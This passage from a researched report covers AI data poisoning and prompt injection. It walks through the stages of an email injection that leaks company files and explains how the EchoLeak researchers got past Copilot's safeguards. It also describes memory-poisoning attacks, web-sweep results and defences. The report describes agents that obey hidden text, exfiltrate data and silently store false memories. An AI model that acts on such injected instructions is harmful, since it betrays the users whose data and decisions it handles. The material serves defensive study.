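The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI picked the subjects on which chatbots are weakest, so its 70% is a poor guide to what most users see. Greene and Shapiro found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions built from propaganda. NPR also checked the first page of ordinary search results and found that search engines left false claims unchallenged more often than chatbots did.

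*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids don't fully explain them. Only 1% of them were to Pravda sites, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources, which would favour Russian state media even without the covert network.

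### Has propaganda reached the weights?

These tests mostly measure live search, which changes a chatbot's context but not its weights. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Two weeks is far too short for the article to have gone through training.

Blocking a site from a model's search tool may not keep its false claims out of the model's answers. GDI gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a list of 191 sites to exclude, and these sites almost vanished from its search results. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34 in the two conditions). The sample is small, but the result fits NewsGuard's observation that Pravda sites republish claims also available elsewhere.

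The best evidence about training data comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 is equivalent to 0.002% of one crawl. Pravda content may also reach models indirectly through Wikipedia, which many developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites.

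A model doesn't necessarily learn the text in Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab gave the opening of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, to see whether it would continue them word for word. It reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, were archived without their text because they load it with a script that the crawler doesn't run.

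DFRLab could not test the Pravda network this way, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. It still predicts that the archived pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. That prediction is too strong, because some developers remove these pages from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the whole network. Also, a model that can recite an article does not necessarily repeat its claims when answering questions.

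There is stronger evidence that other state media affects model weights. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, checked CulturaX, a public training dataset, against news that the Chinese government had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion, shared long passages with this news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a filter that blocked official sites would miss most of them.

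The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models also gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. That comparison is less conclusive, since the difference could partly reflect what Chinese speakers write without state direction.

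Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote the articles for people, and the articles reached the training data because they were free and widely copied. This isn't poisoning, which requires an intention to change a model. Even so, the case is better evidence that propaganda can change weights than anything yet published about the Pravda network, and governments could learn from it what a deliberate campaign might achieve.

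### Artists and site owners

Artists and website owners want to stop developers from training on their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists alter an image slightly before posting it. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but to a model in training it resembles something else, such as a cat. A model that trains on enough of these images, all captioned as dogs, starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog.

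Nightshade's creators reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response to a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator. So few are enough because even an enormous dataset may contain relatively few pictures of any one subject. But the researchers put the images into the training data themselves, and a later tool, LightShed, could detect nearly all Nightshade images and remove the changes. Nightshade's creators say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive so that developers choose to pay for licences. Nightshade could achieve that without damaging any commercial model, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has changed what developers pay for.

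Nepenthes, a tool that a pseudonymous programmer released in 2025, traps web crawlers in an endless series of pages that link only to one another. A crawler that follows the links keeps downloading useless material. The site owner can fill the pages with random text in the hope that a developer will train on it. The trap can't reliably distinguish AI crawlers from those of search engines, so a site that uses it may disappear from search results. It can waste a crawler's time, but there seems to be no published test showing that its text has harmed a model. Developers who filter or rewrite web text are likely to remove much of the gibberish.

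### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. Futurism describes it as an attempt to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting data that sabotages their models. The claim that its members work for major US AI companies comes from a single source, who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the material includes code with subtle logic errors, and supporters call poisoning a necessary "weapon" against advanced AI.

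Faulty code is harder to filter out than random text because it looks like ordinary code. But the research that encouraged such projects, on small numbers of poisoned documents, mostly concerns backdoors, which clean data rarely contradicts. Poison Fountain aims to make models write worse code in general, and every correct program in the training data works against that. Its faulty code would probably have to make up a substantial share of the code that a developer collects, and developers can also run programs to see whether they work. There is no public evidence that the project has damaged a model.

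All these people are adversaries in the sense that they try to make someone else's training go wrong. As a moral judgement, the word is less fair to an artist who alters their own pictures. A developer can avoid the harm by not taking the pictures, although a researcher who later downloads a public dataset may not know it contains them. The word fits Poison Fountain better, because its supporters want to damage the models themselves, whether or not developers obtained their data fairly.

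### Companies that want a recommendation

A company can profit if chatbots recommend its products, and it is easy to influence the chatbots' search results. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page that falsely ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. A day is too short for training, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots must have found the page through live search. Some businesses also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in their pages for AI assistants to promote them.

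Changing a model's weights takes much more work. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 520,000 tokens favouring one company over its rival. It shifted the preference of a 1.3-billion-weight model by 11.2 percentage points, but only 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning. That dose equals roughly 10,000 comments of the length they studied. Each comment had an estimated 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, so a marketer would have to post on about 8 million pages. Comments that looked more like ordinary writing, without question-and-answer labels, had no lasting effect after fine-tuning, even at a hundred times the dose.

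There seems to be no documented case of a company poisoning training data to promote a product, but commercial text does get into weights by accident. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B Base could recall a company's phone number and web address from a paid press release. This might help a little-known firm with no competing descriptions online, but it is a much smaller effect than making a model prefer one airliner manufacturer to another.

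### Insiders

An employee or contractor with access to the training pipeline avoids most of these difficulties. They can add documents after the filters have run, or tamper with the much smaller fine-tuning datasets. Their motive could be money, a grievance, political conviction or pressure from a government.

Insiders can interfere with AI systems, but neither of the two best-known cases involved planted data. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, and that its commercial models were unaffected. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly raised a political topic that users had not asked about, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. Someone had altered the chatbot's standing instructions, so xAI could fix the problem without retraining the model.

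### Has anyone poisoned a production model?

In an early case, outsiders corrupted Tay, a public chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and that adapted to its conversations. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive messages, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Most chatbots today don't update their weights as people talk to them, so the same trick would not work on them.

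There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2026 of outsiders altering a production model's weights by poisoning its training data. Someone may still have succeeded, because a successful attack could be very hard to recognise. To confirm one, investigators would have to find the planted documents in the training data and observe the matching behaviour with web search switched off. Ideally they would also train a second model without the documents and show that it behaves differently. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data, and few could afford to retrain a leading model to check a suspicion.

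A model's behaviour may reveal little about whether it was poisoned, since a backdoor can stay unused for years and a planted belief can look like ordinary bias. Waight and colleagues needed six studies to make their case about state media, and still say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive. The developer is in the best position to find poison, but would have commercial reasons to remove it quietly.

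## How does prompt injection take control of an AI system?

The text a prompt injector plants can take effect as soon as a model reads it, without a developer training on it first, because a language model receives commands and other text in the same input.

### One stream of tokens

Before a model answers, the software around it joins everything in the context into a single sequence of tokens. If s is the standing instructions, u the user's request and d a retrieved document, the model calculates:

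probability of the next token, given s + u + d

Every token in the sequence can affect the model's output. Developers usually add markers to show where the document starts and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learned only from examples how much they matter.

A model can't summarise a document without being influenced by it. The developer wants the document to affect what the summary contains, not which task the model performs. But both kinds of influence pass through the same weights, and fine-tuning has taught the model to carry out requests it finds in its context. A simple ban on following instructions in documents wouldn't work, because users often want the model to follow them, for example when they give an agent a page of installation steps.

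According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), researchers noticed the problem in 2022. The company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May, and in September the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly showed that one added line could make a model abandon a translation task. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In these early cases of direct injection, the attacker typed into the application. The attacker might aim to replace the application's task or to make the model reveal its standing instructions.

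In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors described indirect injection, which needs no access to the application. The planted text can be invisible to a person, such as white letters on a white background. An image can also carry the attack. Rijo describes a test from StakeBench, a 2026 benchmark of shopping agents, in which researchers altered only a product's picture. The agents then chose that product 76.67% of the time, up from 10%.

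### From one email to a leak

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. Suppose an employee called Maria has an assistant that can read her email, search her company's files and send messages. An attack on her could go through these stages:

1. A stranger emails Maria. The message looks routine, but part of it is an instruction meant for her assistant.
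2. Maria asks for a summary of the morning's email. The software retrieves the messages and puts them all in the context, including the stranger's.
3. The model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task and selects a new action, a search for confidential files.
4. The software runs the search with Maria's permissions and adds the results to the context. The access controls allow this, because Maria is entitled to read those files.
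5. The model selects another action that carries the data out, such as an email to the stranger or a request to a web address that contains the data.
6. Maria receives an ordinary summary.

The stranger never logged in, stole a password or ran any code on Maria's computer. The stranger could also send the same email to a thousand other people.

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three stops this theft. If the assistant read only Maria's own notes, the stranger could not reach it. If it had no access to private data, the stranger would have nothing to steal, and if it could not contact the outside world, the files would stay inside the company.

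Meta has turned this into a "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person approves its actions. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. Fogel considers both ideas useful for limiting damage but warns that some attacks work with only two properties. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send data out, because an attacker may want something other than data. StakeBench also describes cases in which shoppers got an acceptable recommendation while the agent quietly disadvantaged a competing seller.

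### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, which can read a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

Copilot used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it searched the employee's emails and files for material relevant to a question and added what it found to the context. An attacker's email could therefore sit in the inbox until the employee asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

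Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the researchers got past three of them in sequence:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text. The researchers worded theirs like a normal business request to a human reader, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise a less common way of writing the same link.
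- A browser policy blocked images from unapproved websites. The researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed.

Copilot put confidential information into the image's address. When the employee's program automatically tried to load the image, it sent that address to the attacker. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so someone who looked only at its list of tools might have concluded that it could not leak anything.

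Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. That is somewhat misleading, because the researchers proved that a stranger could have used the flaw against customers, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports different severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

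A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the records of the user's browser or the employer's network. Its discoverers reported that the attack succeeded in all their controlled tests.

### How an injection persists

In Maria's case, the attack ends when the software clears the context. An injection lasts longer if the attacker can get it into something the software loads again.

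If a company's assistant searches a shared collection of files, an instruction in one of them can return whenever someone asks a related question, until a person finds and removes it. Instructions in tool descriptions can return even more often. An agent reads each tool's description to decide when to use it, so the text can steer the agent before the user has asked for anything involving that tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning, and Rijo dates its documentation in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, to July 2025. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google's browser team has given a similar warning about WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents.

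Stored memory has had the most attention in 2026. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a stranger could plant a false note in a personal agent's memory with one email. They set up a real email server and counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

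The attacker in this study couldn't observe the victim's agent or send a second email, so the researchers built a similar agent and trained a model to write emails that worked on it. On 56 cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's tools and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may resist better. Part of the weakness comes from how people use these agents. An agent may check email on a schedule while its user is away, and few people read the notes it stores.

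A model can refuse an injected instruction and still pass it on. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model sometimes declined to act on a malicious instruction but left it in the memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. Some agents removed the instruction or added a security rule, but others made the problem worse by moving the instruction to a more trusted location.

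*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sorts memory attacks into six classes, one of which exploits the user's consent. The planted text instructs the agent to store a false permission if the user next answers "yes" to an ordinary question, so the user appears to have approved something they never saw. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that the agent relies on in unrelated tasks weeks later. Researchers now have larger test sets for such attacks, including *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,227 hand-checked cases.

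Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. On Monday, an agent that can't send anything out might read a stranger's email and store a false note. On Tuesday, it might handle private files and send messages without reading any outside content, so it would again have only two of the three properties. But Monday's note would be in its context, and the software would treat the note as the agent's own.

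### Browser assistants

An assistant inside a web browser can act on every site where its user is logged in. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. In four of the browsers, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The policy still restricted ordinary web pages, but the agent could open both sites and carry information between them.

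In July 2026 the company Manifold Security published a different kind of attack, which targets Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that the assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but doesn't check that the click is real. Another browser extension can forge the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. This isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, since the attacker adds no hidden text to a document. The model receives a legitimate task that the user never requested, so training it to distrust web pages would not help.

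The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the flaw was still present in mid-July. Anthropic had limited outside extensions to the fixed tasks in May, after an earlier flaw had let them send any request. The user still has to approve the forged task in the default mode, but in the "Act without asking" mode it runs without approval.

### How often do attacks succeed?

The attack success rate can mean either the share of all attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. The second figure is usually much higher, and it grows with the number of attempts allowed.

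Anthropic's September 2026 card reports both for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards in the table are detectors that inspect incoming content. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts allowed per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
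| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |

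Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. Its benchmark reuses 1,804 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 used an earlier version of the benchmark, on which the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

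Changing the test can change a model's score considerably. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. The benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks, while the coding tests use an AI attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios. As Anthropic points out, few real attackers could practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

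The coding results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic's software passes requests that trigger a hacking filter to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but it makes little difference to users which model failed. The filter may also have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 are not a fair sample.

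Attacks succeeded much more often in other tests. In StakeBench's 3,168 trials on two web agents, indirect injection worked between 41.67% and 68.16% of the time, and direct injection worked more than 79% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the tests used different agents, attacker goals and definitions of success.

### What repeated attempts do

A low rate for each attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

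1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, the probability that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% with ten attempts and 87% with 200.

Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the success rate would be 10% whether the attacker made one attempt or a thousand.

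Fable 5.1's results with the older coding attacker show the same pattern. Nine of the 40 scenarios withstood 200 attempts, but practically none would have if every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for a single well-protected target. It may also underestimate the attacker's chances, since an attacker who can see results will learn from each failure.

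An attacker can succeed with an email that rarely works by sending it to many people. If it works on 1% of assistants, sending it to a thousand people will compromise ten assistants on average, and the attacker may not care which ten.

### What each defence guarantees

Training makes a model less likely to obey injected text. In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank the developer's rules above the user's request and both above text from third parties. Google trains its Gemini models on variations of newly discovered attacks, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Such training protects the model wherever people use it, and it needn't make the model less useful. But the model learns only a tendency to resist injected text, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes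 it.

Detectors don't offer a guarantee either. One kind inspects text before the model acts on it, and another inspects the action the model has selected. Anthropic combines the two in its "auto mode", so an attack must get past both. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, detectors for incoming text reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but they helped much less against repeated attempts, and the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

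Limits on permissions can give a guarantee, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model has read. An assistant without access to the payroll files can't leak them. Gavish describes rules of this kind that clean web addresses and restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google can update these rules faster than it can retrain a model. But the guarantee covers only the routes the developer thought of, and EchoLeak's researchers found another through an approved Microsoft service. Fogel has seen lists of approved commands make attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

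User confirmation depends on a person understanding the request and paying attention. It works best for rare and obvious actions, such as a payment to a new recipient. It is a weak defence for an agent that asks dozens of times a day, because people start approving requests without reading them. It also can't help when an agent works in the background without asking, or when the harm is a false summary that looks like a normal answer.

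The strongest guarantees come from designs that separate control from data. The best-known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a small program that sets out the steps. The other reads untrusted content and extracts information from it, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks that against security rules before each action.

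Suppose Maria asks this kind of assistant to summarise her email and send the summary to a colleague. The system fixes the program's two steps before either model reads any email, so a hidden instruction can't add a third step that searches the company's files. If Maria instead asks the assistant to send a document to an address mentioned in an email, the address comes from untrusted content, so the software can block the action or request her approval.

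This protects the choice of actions even if the email completely fools the model that reads it. It doesn't ensure that the information is true, so a malicious email could still distort the summary. Someone also has to write suitable security rules. The design is a poor fit for open-ended work, a kind of work that many people want agents for, because the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

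Researchers are extending the idea to memory. A digest from the security company Adversa AI lists one design that ties each stored note's authority to its source, and another that signs legitimate notes cryptographically. The second reportedly stopped every attack that used unsigned notes. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, though, the agent wrote the false note itself, so a signature would stop that attack only if the system refused to sign notes based on a stranger's email.

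### Solved, or only harder?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic view, citing Anthropic's July test of Opus 5 with full safeguards. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, each of which allowed ten attempts, or 1,290 in total. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, which matters for a product that reads millions of pages. The article also reports OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

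Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly on some tasks. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in February 2026 a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer's screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a similar test in September, 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with successes in two of 14 scenarios.

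Results can also reverse quickly when the attacker improves. In July, Gray Swan's coding attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, a stronger version succeeded on 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. Only the September test included requests that the software passed to the older model, which may explain part of the difference. But the July figure was clearly not an upper limit on what an attacker could do. Anthropic makes the same general point, citing 2025 research in which attackers got past many published defences by adapting to each one.

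Fogel calls the problem unsolved because models still can't reliably separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and retrieved text. Gavish agrees that it isn't something a company can "solve" and move on from. The measured gains mean that attackers need more skill or more attempts, but they can still succeed. That small remaining risk may be acceptable in an assistant that only summarises newsletters, but for an agent that can make payments or read medical records, developers need limits that still hold after an injection succeeds.

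## Who plants prompt injections, and what do they get from them?

Researchers have shown that prompt injection can steal data, but their tests don't show who uses it in practice. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections that people had planted on the public web. It found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence or deter AI readers, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction.

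### Google's sweep of the web

Google's threat intelligence researchers searched several snapshots of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. They first used a program to find common injection phrases, such as ones that tell a model to disregard its instructions. They then used Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage and check whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

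Most of the program's matches were false alarms. The phrases attackers use also appear in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, and a program that only matches patterns can't distinguish a quotation from an attack.

The real injections were mostly harmless too. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that asked AI assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Some site owners gave helpful guidance, such as asking for extra context in summaries of their pages. Others tried to keep AI agents away or get their business recommended. Google labelled attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy it as malicious. Even these seemed to come mostly from individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and Google saw few signs of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

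The malicious group grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

The sweep also had large blind spots. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling, which excludes most social media, and it contains no private email or company documents. Searching for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page.

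### Most injectors own the page

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched. This rate is a minimum because their method misses many of the same kinds of injection as Google's.

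Site operators placed 80.6% of these injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that others supplied to a site, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. So the typical injector hasn't broken into anything or added text to someone else's site.

The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then sorted all 15,387 by aim. An injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

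| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites | Typical request to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse or train on this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in a form or reply |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task |
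| Promote a business, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Cite this site, or write only praise |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal standing instructions or secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive, but the distinction is less clear in practice because much of the disruption targets the same crawlers and scrapers that the defensive messages are meant to deter. A site owner who asks a scraper for random numbers may just want to make the copied page useless. Google found a more elaborate injection that sends AI readers to a page of text that never finishes loading, much like the crawler traps that activists build.

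In these cases, site owners gain some control over who uses their site. For example, an employer can add an instruction to a job application form telling any AI to include an odd word, then pick out the applications that an agent filled in. But injections meant as a deterrent can also inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong, such as a reader who gets a poem about corn instead of the summary they wanted.

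Pranksters get amusement, and perhaps proof that a machine has read their page. A Unit 42 report describes one page with instructions to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

These messages rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, asking the models only to summarise the page containing the message and presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models reading plain text, a format that removes the signs that a passage was hidden. But the researchers did not test complete agents with tools, so these rates don't measure how often an injection would lead to a harmful action.

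### Companies that want a recommendation

A business that gets an AI assistant to recommend it may win customers who never learn why it was recommended. Google found sites that asked assistants to call their company the best, and some text that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Khodayari and colleagues also found 48 injections meant to promote job candidates to employers' screening tools.

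Microsoft (2026) found a more persistent method, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", that targets an assistant's stored memory. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks it, the link sends their own assistant a prewritten request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

The method is hard to defend against because the request reaches the model as though the user had typed it, so training the model to put users' instructions above those in web pages won't help much.

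Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. All were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminals or scammers among them. Free software, advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory", makes the buttons easy to add. This method needs only one click from each customer, while a marketer who wanted to change a model's weights might have to post on millions of pages.

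Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, and an assistant saved the site's name in its memories. It did not measure how many people had clicked on the real links or whether their assistants' recommendations changed. Its story about a finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. Microsoft also says results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. The evidence shows that companies are trying to plant recommendations, but not how much business they have gained.

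### Thieves and vandals

Most reports of theft and sabotage come from companies that sell protection against them, including Forcepoint, Zscaler, Proofpoint, Barracuda and Palo Alto Networks (through Unit 42). The pages they describe are real, but the companies have a commercial reason to treat a hidden line of text as a serious attack even when there is no sign that it worked.

Unit 42 published its report in March 2026, several weeks before Google's. Its most important case was a scam advert for "military glasses", which it had first reported in December 2025. The page had a fake discount, fake customer comments and 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. The scammer hid the text in many ways, including tiny type, encoded text and several languages, so that at least one version might get through. An approved advert would reach people who may pay for the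 glasses. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

The report describes 12 cases and gives percentages for a larger collection whose size it does not state. Attempts to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6% of that collection, and attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. The figure for attempts to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the chart.

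Unit 42 ranks severity by what would happen if the injection worked, because it can rarely see whether one did. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent with database access ever visits the page. Another critical case combines destructive commands with a demand to stop scraping the site. Its author may be a vandal or, just as easily, a site owner making an extreme threat to keep scrapers away, and neither would make money from the damage.

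In April, Forcepoint also reported ten live pages. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes attempts to obtain a secret key, delete backup files, collect donations and send $5,000 through PayPal, but names no victims. The PayPal page is also in Unit 42's report, so adding the two companies' totals would count some cases twice.

Some of its pages also have more innocent explanations. The one that asks for a secret key tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden prize in a hacking exercise, so it may be part of a puzzle. Another page, which Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated of the ten, contains text labelled "AI funnies" that is meant to make Anthropic's models refuse to answer. Sewani suspects the label is meant to fool anyone reviewing the code, but the text could also be a joke.

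The PayPal request is much harder to explain as self-defence. It includes an exact amount and payment steps, and could work only on an agent with access to the user's account and permission to spend that much.

### Fake software for agents

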